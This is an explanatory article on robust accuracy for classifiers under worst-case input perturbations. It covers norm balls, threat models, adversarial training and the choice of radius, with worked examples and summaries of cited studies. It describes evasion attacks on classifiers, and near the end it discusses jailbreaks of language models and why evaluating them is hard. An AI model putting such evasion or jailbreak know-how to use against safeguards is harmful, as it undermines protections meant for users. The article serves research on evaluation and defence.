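# Scoring machine learning models under worst-case perturbation: robust accuracy, its constraints and its measurement

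## What changes when a model is scored on perturbed data

Robust accuracy measures how often a machine learning model gives the right answer when an adversary may alter each input, within stated limits, before the model receives it. The measure comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. Researchers apply robust accuracy mostly to classifiers, which are models that assign each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or a digit from 0 to 9 for a scanned character.

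Developers usually score a classifier without an adversary. They fit the model to one set of labelled examples, the training set, and then run it on a separate set, the test set. The share of test examples that the model labels correctly is its clean accuracy. This figure predicts performance in use only if future inputs come from the same source as the test examples. Spam and malware break that condition because the people who write them change them to evade detection. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) argued that classical evaluation cannot reliably assess the security of spam filters and malware detectors. They instead measured how a classifier's performance falls as the adversary gains more freedom to alter the samples.

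The adversary in this setting acts after training has finished. Biggio and colleagues state explicitly that the adversary may modify test data but not training data. Planting bad examples in the training set is a different attack, called data poisoning, and robust accuracy does not measure a model's resistance to it.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial risk

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. The 0-1 loss, $\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]$, equals 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. On a test set of $n$ examples,

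$$\text{clean accuracy} = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i].$$

The evaluator assigns each input $x$ a perturbation set $U(x)$, which contains every input that the adversary may submit in place of $x$. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, let the user specify any such set, though they work mostly with balls. A ball of radius ε contains every input within distance ε of $x$. The distance measure and the size of ε depend on the application.

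The worst-case 0-1 loss on an example is

$$\max_{x'\in U(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')\neq y].$$

It equals 1 if $U(x)$ contains even one input that the classifier gets wrong. Such an input is an adversarial example. Robust accuracy is the share of test examples whose worst-case loss is 0:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x'\in U(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')\neq y_i].$$

A test example counts as correct only if the classifier is right on every input in its perturbation set. If the set contains a million inputs and the classifier gets one wrong, the example adds nothing to the score.

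Adversarial risk is the same idea stated for the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that the examples come from, and for any loss function $\ell$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x'\in U(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

With the 0-1 loss, adversarial risk is the probability that the adversary can defeat the classifier on a new example. Robust accuracy on a test set estimates one minus this probability. Training usually needs a graded loss, such as cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Adversarial risk under a graded loss is not a proportion, so it does not directly give robust accuracy. In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang use "adversarial risk" only for the 0-1 version and call the graded version "expected adversarial loss".

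At radius zero the ball contains only $x$, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. At any larger radius the ball still contains $x$, so a classifier that errs on $x$ also errs somewhere in $U(x)$, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Robust accuracy also cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one with the same centre. The bound by clean accuracy is guaranteed only when $x$ belongs to its own perturbation set. If an evaluator allowed only copies of a photograph rotated by exactly ten degrees, a classifier could in principle do better on the rotated copies than on the originals.

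The set also needs a limit. Ginodi (2010), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, observes that an unconstrained adversary will alter the data until they carry no information. If $U(x)$ were the whole input space, any classifier that outputs more than one label would be wrong somewhere in $U(x)$ for every example and would score zero. Only a model that gives every input the same label could score above zero.

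### A linear classifier with five test points

For example, a classifier with weights $w=(2,1)$ and offset $b=0$ gives a pair of numbers $x=(x_1,x_2)$ the score $w\cdot x+b=2x_1+x_2$. It answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative, and a score of exactly zero counts as an error. The signed margin of an example is its correct label $y$ times its score, $y(w\cdot x+b)$. The signed margin is positive when the answer is correct, and its absolute value is the score's distance from zero.

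Now let the adversary change each coordinate by up to ε. The perturbation set is then a square with sides of length 2ε around the input, which mathematicians call an $\ell_\infty$ ball. Against an example with label +1, the adversary wants to lower the score. Reducing $x_1$ by ε takes off 2ε, and reducing $x_2$ by ε takes off another ε. The two coordinates contribute separately, so the adversary can do no better than push both to the limit. The total loss is 3ε, which is ε times $|2|+|1|$, the $\ell_1$ norm of $w$. Against an example with label −1, the adversary raises both coordinates and removes the same 3ε from the signed margin. Hence

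$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y(w\cdot x'+b)=y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

and the classifier is right on the whole square exactly when the signed margin exceeds 3ε.

| Example | Input | Label | Signed margin | Worst margin, ε = 0.5 | Worst margin, ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.1) | +1 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| B | (−0.5, −0.2) | −1 | 1.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| C | (0.8, 0.4) | +1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
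| D | (−1.2, −0.6) | −1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| E | (−0.3, 0.1) | +1 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −2.6 |

Clean accuracy is 4/5, since only E has a negative signed margin. At ε = 0.5 the adversary can reduce each margin by 1.5. Only C and D are still classified correctly, so robust accuracy is 2/5. At ε = 0.7 the adversary can reduce each margin by 2.1, which takes C's margin to −0.1 and robust accuracy to 1/5. The classifier is the same in every column, so a robust accuracy has a definite meaning only when its perturbation set is stated.

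Other balls give the same formula with a different norm of $w$. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, use the general version, in which the "dual norm" $\|w\|^*$ is the largest value of $w\cdot\delta$ for a perturbation $\delta$ of length 1. For ordinary straight-line distance, the dual norm is $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24. At ε = 0.5 the adversary could then remove only 1.12, so B would still be classified correctly and robust accuracy would be 3/5. The linear case is easy because a formula gives the worst point. Neural networks generally have no such formula, so an evaluator has to search for the worst point or prove that no point in the ball is misclassified.

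Random perturbations do far less damage than worst-case perturbations of the same size. If each coordinate of the five inputs moves by an amount drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, A is misclassified 9% of the time and B about 2%. C and D are never misclassified, and E is classified correctly a quarter of the time. Expected accuracy is about 83%, slightly above the clean figure of 80%, while robust accuracy over the same squares is 40%. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, also found a wide gap in a small neural network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had a test error of 1.64%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, caused no errors on the training images. Distortions computed to make the network fail reduced its accuracy on those images to zero at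 an average size of 0.058.

### Ordinary error and boundary error

At ε = 0.5 the classifier fails on three of the five examples. It misclassifies E even without perturbation. It classifies the unperturbed A and B correctly, but both lie close enough to the decision boundary, the line where the score changes sign, for the adversary to push them across.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned this observation into an identity. Natural error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$, is the probability that the classifier is wrong on the unaltered input. Boundary error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$, is the probability that it is right on the unaltered input but that the input lies within ε of the decision boundary. Robust error is one minus robust accuracy, and

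$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

For the five examples, robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error: 3/5 = 1/5 + 2/5 at ε = 0.5, and 4/5 = 1/5 + 3/5 at ε = 0.7. Natural error does not depend on the radius, so a larger ball changes only the boundary term. That term equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, so the split can be computed whenever an evaluator publishes both figures. The split can distinguish models with the same robust error. A model with a robust error of 60% might have 55 points of natural error, which would make it a poor classifier even without an adversary. Another might have 5 points of natural error and 55 of boundary error, in which case its developers would mainly need to reduce its sensitivity to perturbation.

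The identity holds because boundary error counts only examples that the classifier gets right before perturbation. Ashtiani and colleagues use a looser quantity, margin loss, which counts every example whose perturbation set contains two inputs with different predicted labels. This can include examples already counted in natural error, so the sum of natural error and margin loss is only an upper bound on robust error. At ε = 0.5, margin loss includes the misclassified example E, because parts of the square around E lie on the correct side of the boundary. Margin loss is therefore 3/5, and adding the natural error of 1/5 gives 4/5, while the robust error is 3/5.

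Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, but high clean accuracy does not guarantee any robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues construct an extreme case, with inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and a correct label that flips every ε. A classifier that reproduces the labels exactly has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a flip, so its boundary error and its robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%. The case is contrived because the correct label itself changes within ε of each input, and one could well object to counting the accurate classifier's answers there as mistakes. It still shows that clean and robust accuracy can rank two classifiers in opposite orders.

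### Why the maximum sits inside the expectation

In the formula for adversarial risk, the position of the maximum fixes what the adversary knows. An example arrives, the adversary inspects it along with its correct label, picks the worst allowed replacement for that particular example, and only then does the averaging take place. A maximum outside the expectation would describe an adversary who has to commit to one perturbation $\delta$ in advance and apply it to everything. That adversary is weaker:

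$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big],$$

because an adversary who sees each example first is free to use the same $\delta$ every time.

In the five examples, with ε = 0.5, an adversary who must apply the same shift to every example can lower accuracy only to 3/5, while one who perturbs each example separately can lower it to 2/5. Lowering the score hurts A, C and E, which have label +1, and helps B and D, which have label −1. A shared shift of −0.5 in both coordinates makes the classifier get A wrong, leaves E wrong and moves B further onto the correct side, so accuracy is 3/5. The opposite shift makes B wrong but E right, so accuracy is 4/5. No shared shift can make both A and B wrong.

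In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) studied both kinds of adversary, with perturbations that delete up to $K$ features by setting them to zero. They call the version with one shared deletion "less pessimistic", but it is harder to compute. Training against separate deletions reduces to a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that software solves efficiently. With a shared deletion, they could solve the problem only when there were few enough combinations of features to try one by one. Separate deletions are easier because the maximum and the sum can be swapped, a step that Ginodi also uses. With separate perturbations, the worst joint attack consists of the worst attack on each example, so an evaluator can attack a test set one example at a time, in any order, and get the same result as attacking all the examples jointly.

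An intermediate option gives the adversary a total budget to divide among the examples. Xu and colleagues prefer this for training because, they argue, simultaneous worst cases across many samples lead to "overly conservative" solutions. Their main theorem concerns support vector machines, linear classifiers that developers fit by penalising every training example whose signed margin falls below 1. When no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, the worst total penalty under a shared budget $c$ equals the ordinary total penalty plus $c\|w\|^*$. Practitioners had long added this kind of penalty on large weights, known as regularization, to keep the model from overfitting. For scoring a deployed system, separate budgets seem better in most cases, because an attacker such as a spammer can rewrite one message and still rewrite the next.

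### From robust optimization to adversarial training

The mathematics predates its use against attackers. Robust optimization is a method for choosing the decision that does best when uncertain quantities take their worst values within a given "uncertainty set". In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trace such formulations to the statistician Abraham Wald. During the 2000s, several groups applied the method to support vector machines, treating each input as known only up to some bounded disturbance.

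Globerson and Roweis were as concerned with accidental failures as with adversaries. A camera pixel can die, for example, or a word like "hurricane" can indicate spam one month and disappear from it the next. They used the worst case so that they would not have to model how features go missing. In one experiment, they generated data with 20 features, one far more informative than the rest, and deleted that feature from the test data with increasing probability. The error of a standard support vector machine rose, while that of their robust classifier stayed roughly constant.

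Biggio and colleagues studied evasion by real opponents, people who write malicious PDF files. Earlier work on evasion had covered linear classifiers and a limited class of others. Their attack works on any classifier whose score is differentiable, including neural networks. It follows the gradient of the score downhill, towards "legitimate", while keeping the altered sample within a maximum distance of the original. They raised this maximum step by step to simulate increasingly pessimistic scenarios.

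Szegedy and colleagues brought the subject to image recognition and introduced the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found such a change that was hard to see. This contradicted the common assumption that a network that generalizes well will classify near-identical images alike. Many readers took the result as a flaw peculiar to deep networks, though *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same problem. Researchers are still studying why adversarial examples occur, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

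An obvious remedy was to train on adversarial examples, but at first the cost of computing them made this impractical. Mądry and colleagues gave the remedy its standard form. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed perturbations, they proposed to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

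The inner maximization corresponds to attacking a given model, and the outer minimization to training a robust one. Adversarial training alternates between them. For each training example, it searches the perturbation set for an input with high loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the inputs found. If training could bring the objective close to zero, no attack could find an allowed perturbation that causes an error.

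Against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, their best MNIST network was more than 89% accurate, and their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, was 46% accurate. Accuracy was over 95% on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10 against weaker attacks, which the adversary had to prepare without direct access to the network. These figures cover only particular attacks, so robust accuracy over the full perturbation sets could be lower.

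Adversarial training remains the most widely used way to make neural networks robust, according to Xu and Zhang. But late in training, often just after the developer reduces the size of the parameter updates, robust accuracy on the test set can start to fall even though the adversarial loss on the training set keeps improving. Researchers call this robust overfitting. A low adversarial loss during training is therefore weak evidence of robustness on new inputs, and the evaluator has to run the worst-case test again on examples the model has never seen.

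## Specifying which perturbations are allowed

Before testing a model, the evaluator has to define the threat model, which consists of the perturbation set, what the adversary knows and what counts as success. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. They also argue that an attack must stay within the stated threat model to refute such a claim. If a developer claims robustness to changes of Euclidean length up to 1.5, an attack that needs a longer change is worth knowing about but does not refute the claim.

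### Measuring the size of a change

Most evaluations of image classifiers use a ball, whose shape depends on the distance measure. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. That makes $d=32\times32\times3=3072$ numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of 3072 changes. Its size has four common measures:

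$$\|\delta\|_0=\#\{i:\delta_i\neq 0\},\quad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\quad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\quad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

In an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the adversary can change every value in the image by up to ε, which tends to look like faint noise over the whole picture. An $\ell_2$ ball limits the straight-line length of the change, so the adversary can change the whole image slightly or a small area more strongly. An $\ell_1$ ball limits the total change, and the most damaging perturbations in it usually alter few values. An $\ell_0$ ball limits only how many values change, so with a limit of ten, the adversary can turn ten values from darkest to brightest. (Strictly, $\ell_0$ is not a norm, because doubling a perturbation does not double the count.) Some researchers count pixels instead of values, and ten colour pixels hold thirty values, so the evaluator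 has to state the unit.

In two dimensions the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ balls are a square, a disc and a diamond. Against the linear classifier with weights (2, 1), the most damaging perturbation in a diamond with ε = 0.5 changes only the first coordinate. It lowers the signed margin by 1.0, compared with 1.5 for the square and 1.12 for the disc. An $\ell_0$ adversary who may change one coordinate by any amount can make the classifier misclassify all five examples.

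A model that is robust within one of these balls may do badly within another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a model robust to dense perturbations, which are spread across the input, can be much weaker against sparse ones. They also note that $\ell_0$ has no established benchmark.

### Customary radii

Researchers mostly reuse a few radii. For CIFAR-10 they are 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 in $\ell_2$ and 12 in $\ell_1$. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, they are 4/255, 3.0 and 40 in the same norms. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, took its $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ radii from earlier work, where researchers aimed to keep the ball small enough that the true label should not change.

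These radii do not lie on a common scale. At a corner of the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ ball, every value has moved by 8/255, and the straight-line distance from the centre is

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74,$$

about three and a half times the customary $\ell_2$ radius. The same corner is about 96 away in $\ell_1$, eight times the customary radius there. The $\ell_\infty$ ball is not simply the largest, though, because the other two allow much bigger changes to a single value. The table gives these changes in brightness levels, of which a stored image has 256, numbered 0 to 255.

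| CIFAR-10 ball | Largest change to one value | Change to each value if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels |
| $\ell_2$, radius 0.5 | 127.5 levels | 2.3 levels |
| $\ell_1$, radius 12 | 255 levels, the full range | 1.0 level |

A model with a robust accuracy of 70% in the $\ell_2$ ball and 60% in the $\ell_\infty$ ball is therefore not necessarily better at resisting $\ell_2$ changes. One score limits the other only when one ball contains the other. For example, the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 contains the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 2.3/255, so a model's robust accuracy in the $\ell_2$ ball cannot exceed its robust accuracy in the $\ell_\infty$ ball. Using the same budget names for both norms can make their scores look comparable when they are not. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses five budgets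 from "Extreme Low" to "Extreme High", and "Medium" means 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ but 0.5 in $\ell_2$.

The effect of an $\ell_2$ radius also depends on image resolution. An $\ell_2$ change of 3.0, spread evenly, alters each value by about 2.0 levels in an image of 224 by 224 pixels but by only about 1.5 levels at 299 by 299. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 allows the same change to each value at any resolution.

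Rounding and scaling can also alter the set. Some entries on the RobustBench leaderboard note that their developers used 0.031 instead of 8/255. Since 0.031 × 255 = 7.9, the radius of that ball is about 1% smaller, and robust accuracy in it is at least as high. The gap can be wider for stored images, because brightness comes in whole levels and a limit of 7.9 permits a change of only 7. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that earlier work had largely ignored the whole-number requirement. Its attacks search over continuous values and then round the result. If rounding makes an attack fail, they search nearby whole-number images for one that succeeds.

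A larger error can arise when software rescales the inputs. Many networks first divide pixel values by their standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25 and the evaluator applies a radius of 8/255 after the division, the adversary can change the original pixels by only 2/255.

### The valid input range

No image has a brightness value below 0 or above 1, so the adversary can use only the part of the ball that lies inside the box $[0,1]^d$. For instance, a white pixel can only get darker. *Representational Geometry* therefore reports perturbation sizes measured after clamping (moving out-of-range values to the nearest limit) alongside the nominal radii.

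The box matters most for sparse perturbations. Without it, an $\ell_0$ ball is unbounded, and an $\ell_1$ adversary with radius 12 attacking a linear model would change a single value by 12, although a value can move by at most 1. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) calculated that, for randomly drawn images, the best $\ell_1$ step within the box changes a number of values somewhat more than twice the radius, or roughly 24 of CIFAR-10's 3072 values at radius 12.

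They also found that earlier $\ell_1$ attacks handled the box badly, because they moved a candidate to the nearest point of the ball and then clamped it, which can waste part of the budget. For an image with just two values, (0.9, 0.5), an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.4, and a candidate at (1.5, 0.9), the nearest point of the ball is (1.2, 0.6). Clamping turns it into (1.0, 0.6), which uses only 0.2 of the allowed 0.4. The nearest point that satisfies both limits is (1.0, 0.8), which uses all of it. According to Croce and Hein, earlier papers overestimated $\ell_1$ robustness partly because their attacks could not reach some of the allowed images.

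### What the adversary knows and wants

An adversary with white-box access knows the whole model, including its parameters. One with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the answers, sometimes with a limit on the number of queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the adversary has full knowledge, in line with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its opponents know how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers for each input, as long as it is easy to replace and an adversary cannot extract it by querying the system.

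Robust accuracy assumes the strongest possible adversary, because it counts every error in the perturbation set, whether or not a real attacker could find it. Limiting the adversary's knowledge instead gives accuracy against a particular kind of attacker, which is at least as high as robust accuracy.

The adversary's goal determines which errors count. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a label the adversary chose. In some applications, only one kind of error helps the adversary. Malware authors, for example, want their programs to pass as harmless and gain nothing when a harmless program is flagged. If +1 means spam in the five-point example and only spammers alter their messages, the classifier still fails on A and E at ε = 0.5, but nobody attacks B, so accuracy is 3/5 instead of 2/5.

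### Justifying the radius

A radius can be based on the precision of the sensor or file format. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* observes that images with 8 bits per value discard any detail finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to smaller differences. This argument supports a radius below 1/255, far less than the usual 8/255. A noisy camera could justify a larger radius. Ginodi, who modelled perturbations as random noise, suggested setting the noise level from physical considerations, for example when developers train on data from an expensive sensor and deploy a cheaper one.

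When a model faces a real attacker, the radius can represent the attacker's budget. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that an imperfect malware detector can still be useful if it relies on features that are expensive for the attacker to change. If changing feature $j$ by one unit costs $c_j$ and the attacker has a budget $B$, the allowed set contains every input with $\sum_j c_j|\delta_j|\le B$, which is a stretched $\ell_1$ ball.

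The usual argument for images is visibility, and the evidence is mixed. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a study with 30 pairs of original and perturbed photographs at each radius. Viewers' error rate was 65% at 4/255, 39% at 8/255 and 12% at 16/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers sorted 50 images, half of them perturbed, and identified 27% of the perturbed images at 8/255 and only 42% at 16/255.

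The tasks differed, but so did the attacks, and the attack clearly affects how altered an image looks. In a second test from the 2026 paper, viewers saw 40 images, all perturbed at 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images made by one attack and about 30% of those made by another.

Visibility also depends on the medium. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which covers attacks on models that read ballots, treats changes as unnoticeable up to about 8/255 on a screen and 16/255 in print. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), by contrast, concludes from human trials that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice. At a radius of 8/255, some perturbations seem to be visible and others not, so "imperceptible" poorly describes the ball as a whole.

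A different norm would not fix this. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several distance measures with people's judgements of when two images become just noticeably different, and none matched well. The $\ell_3$ norm, which is rarely used, came closest, but its fit varied considerably. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing a few important edges can change what people see in an image even when the norm of the change is small.

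### The distance between classes

Class separation limits the radius at which perfect robust accuracy is possible. If two images with different labels are at most 2ε apart, their balls share at least one image, and no classifier can give that image both labels. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet. The last column of the table below is half the smaller of the two minimum distances.

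| Dataset | Usual ε | Minimum distance within training set | Minimum distance from test to training set | Half the smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

All four radii are below the limit. Yang and colleagues had to exclude a few images to get these figures. They removed three of the 73,257 images in SVHN because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had three duplicate pairs and two noisy images.

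They also proved that separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and the adversary moves an image by at most ε, with ε less than $r$. The altered image is within ε of its own class and, by the triangle inequality, at least $2r-\varepsilon$ from every other class, which is more than ε. A classifier that picks the nearest class is therefore right for every such change.

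The proof requires the distance to every image that a class could contain, but developers have only a sample. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes the resulting problem: an image can be far from all other classes but even farther from the known examples of its own class, so picking the nearest example gives the wrong label.

Class separation also permits a wide range of radii, up to 0.106 (27/255) for CIFAR-10, which is more than three times the customary value. It does not determine the best radius for training either. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the best training radius was about twice the value that class separation suggested for a simple two-dimensional dataset, and less than a fifth of the suggested value for CIFAR-10. Finally, the measurements cover only images in the datasets. An altered image could come to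 look like another class without being near any recorded example of that class, which is a problem for the rules on what counts as correct.

### Images outside the norm balls

A small rotation or shift barely changes how a picture looks but can greatly change its pixel values. For example, if an image consists of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere except possibly at the edge. This is the largest possible $\ell_\infty$ change, and for a CIFAR-10 image the $\ell_2$ distance is about 55.

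In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) defined a perturbation set in terms of such movements. The adversary may rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to roughly 10% in each direction, or 3 pixels for CIFAR-10. An angle and two shifts describe every allowed image, so the researchers could try a grid of 775 combinations, with 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis. Standard networks' accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Robust accuracy over the full set could be lower because the grid skips intermediate angles and shifts. The researchers also found that robustness to pixel changes did not imply robustness to rotations and shifts.

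A patch attack covers part of an image with a pattern of the adversary's choice, as a sticker would. If $m$ is a mask that equals 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ is the pattern, the altered image is

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the images value by value. The evaluator has to fix the patch's size and shape and where it may go. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 784 positions and covers 75 of its 3072 values. Every perturbation of this kind lies in the $\ell_0$ ball of radius 75, but that ball also contains changes scattered across the image, which no sticker could produce.

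Another approach replaces pixel distance with an estimate of perceived difference. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) use LPIPS, which runs two images through a neural network and compares its internal activations. They rescale the activations in each layer, join them into one vector $\phi(x)$, and allow every image $x'$ with $\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon$. In a study of seven kinds of perturbation, this distance correlated well with how visible people found the changes. The allowed set includes many slight distortions and recolourings but excludes conspicuous patches, even those that don't change what the picture shows.

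LPIPS distances give a rough sense of how large the customary ball is. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average of 0.067 for attacks at 8/255, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and 0.006 for high-quality JPEG compression. In *RAID* (2025), a dataset of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated images, the average was 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255.

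The drawback is that the boundary of the set now depends on a neural network, so an evaluator who uses LPIPS has to name the exact network as well as the radius. The network is also vulnerable to perturbations itself. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that imperceptible perturbations can often change which of two images such a measure scores as closer to a third.

### Text and tabular records

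Adding 0.03 to a word means nothing, so perturbation sets for text consist of discrete edits. The evaluator might list acceptable substitutes for each word and let the adversary replace up to $K$ words. For a sentence of 20 words with five substitutes each and $K=3$, the set has

$$1+20\cdot5+\binom{20}{2}5^2+\binom{20}{3}5^3=147{,}351$$

members, including the original. A program can check them all for a short sentence, but the number grows quickly with length and with $K$. The difficult part is the list itself, because a synonym that fits one sentence can reverse the meaning of another.

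For misspellings, the evaluator can limit how many characters the adversary inserts, deletes or replaces. Spammers misspell telltale words to get past filters, and Gilmer and colleagues praise earlier work on spam for starting from that observed behaviour.

Tabular records, such as loan applications, mix quantities with different units and rules. A single radius treats a change of one year in age like a change of one euro in income unless the evaluator rescales the columns. Some fields are beyond the applicant's control, others accept only whole numbers, and a total must equal the sum of its parts. A sensible set contains only records that an applicant could submit, perhaps with the cost limit described above. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) use $\ell_p$ norms because most attacks do, but they acknowledge a debate over whether these norms mean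 anything outside images.

Allowed changes to software are also hard to specify because the classifier often receives a list of features extracted from a program, not the program itself. Even a small change to this list may not correspond to any working program. Code can also be completely rewritten without changing what the program does. Carlini and colleagues therefore note that changes to malware need not be small, as long as the program still does its harmful work.

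### Why language models have no agreed ball

Evaluators require an altered photograph to stay within a ball around the original, as a proxy for leaving its content unchanged. Without this limit, an adversary could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and "dog" would be the right answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why this reasoning does not apply to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. The model should never produce such content, whatever the input, so it does not matter how close the prompt is to an original one, and researchers almost always let the adversary send any text.

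In the notation of robust accuracy, $U(x)$ becomes the set of all texts and is the same for every test example. The model fails for a given kind of harmful output if any text elicits it, so a model that fails on one bizarre prompt gets the same score as one that fails on thousands. An evaluator could restrict the adversary to adding 20 tokens (word fragments) to a fixed request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible additions. This set is well defined, but real attackers have no reason to stay within it.

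Rando and colleagues list other reasons why evaluation has become harder. Some allowed inputs are uninteresting, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage that the user has supplied. Some threat models let the adversary retrain the model as well as choose its input. Evaluators commonly use another language model to classify answers as harmful or harmless, and its classifications are sometimes wrong. Companies update their models without notice, so two teams may unknowingly test different systems. These problems arise mainly with open-ended safety rules. If a language model only sorts reviews into positive and negative, the right answer again depends on the input, and an evaluator can use a word-substitution set.

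### Do small-norm rules describe real attackers?

Gilmer and colleagues say that most research on defences assumes an adversary who receives a random test example and may change it only within a small norm ball. They object that no real attacker works under these rules. To find out where such rules might apply, they sort attackers by which inputs each is free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
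|---|---|
| A change to a given input that people cannot detect | No convincing case found |
| Any change to a given input that preserves its content | A pirated boxing broadcast, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to people | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without alarming the guards |
| Any input that carries the required content or function | Spam, malware |
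| Anything | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The norm ball comes closest to the first row, indistinguishable perturbations. "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no real product or system that fits this row. It also reviewed the examples offered in other papers. A vandal who wants to confuse self-driving cars can knock over a stop sign or cover it with a bag, which is easier and more reliable than computing subtle stickers. Malware authors choose their own starting point and can rewrite as much code as they like.

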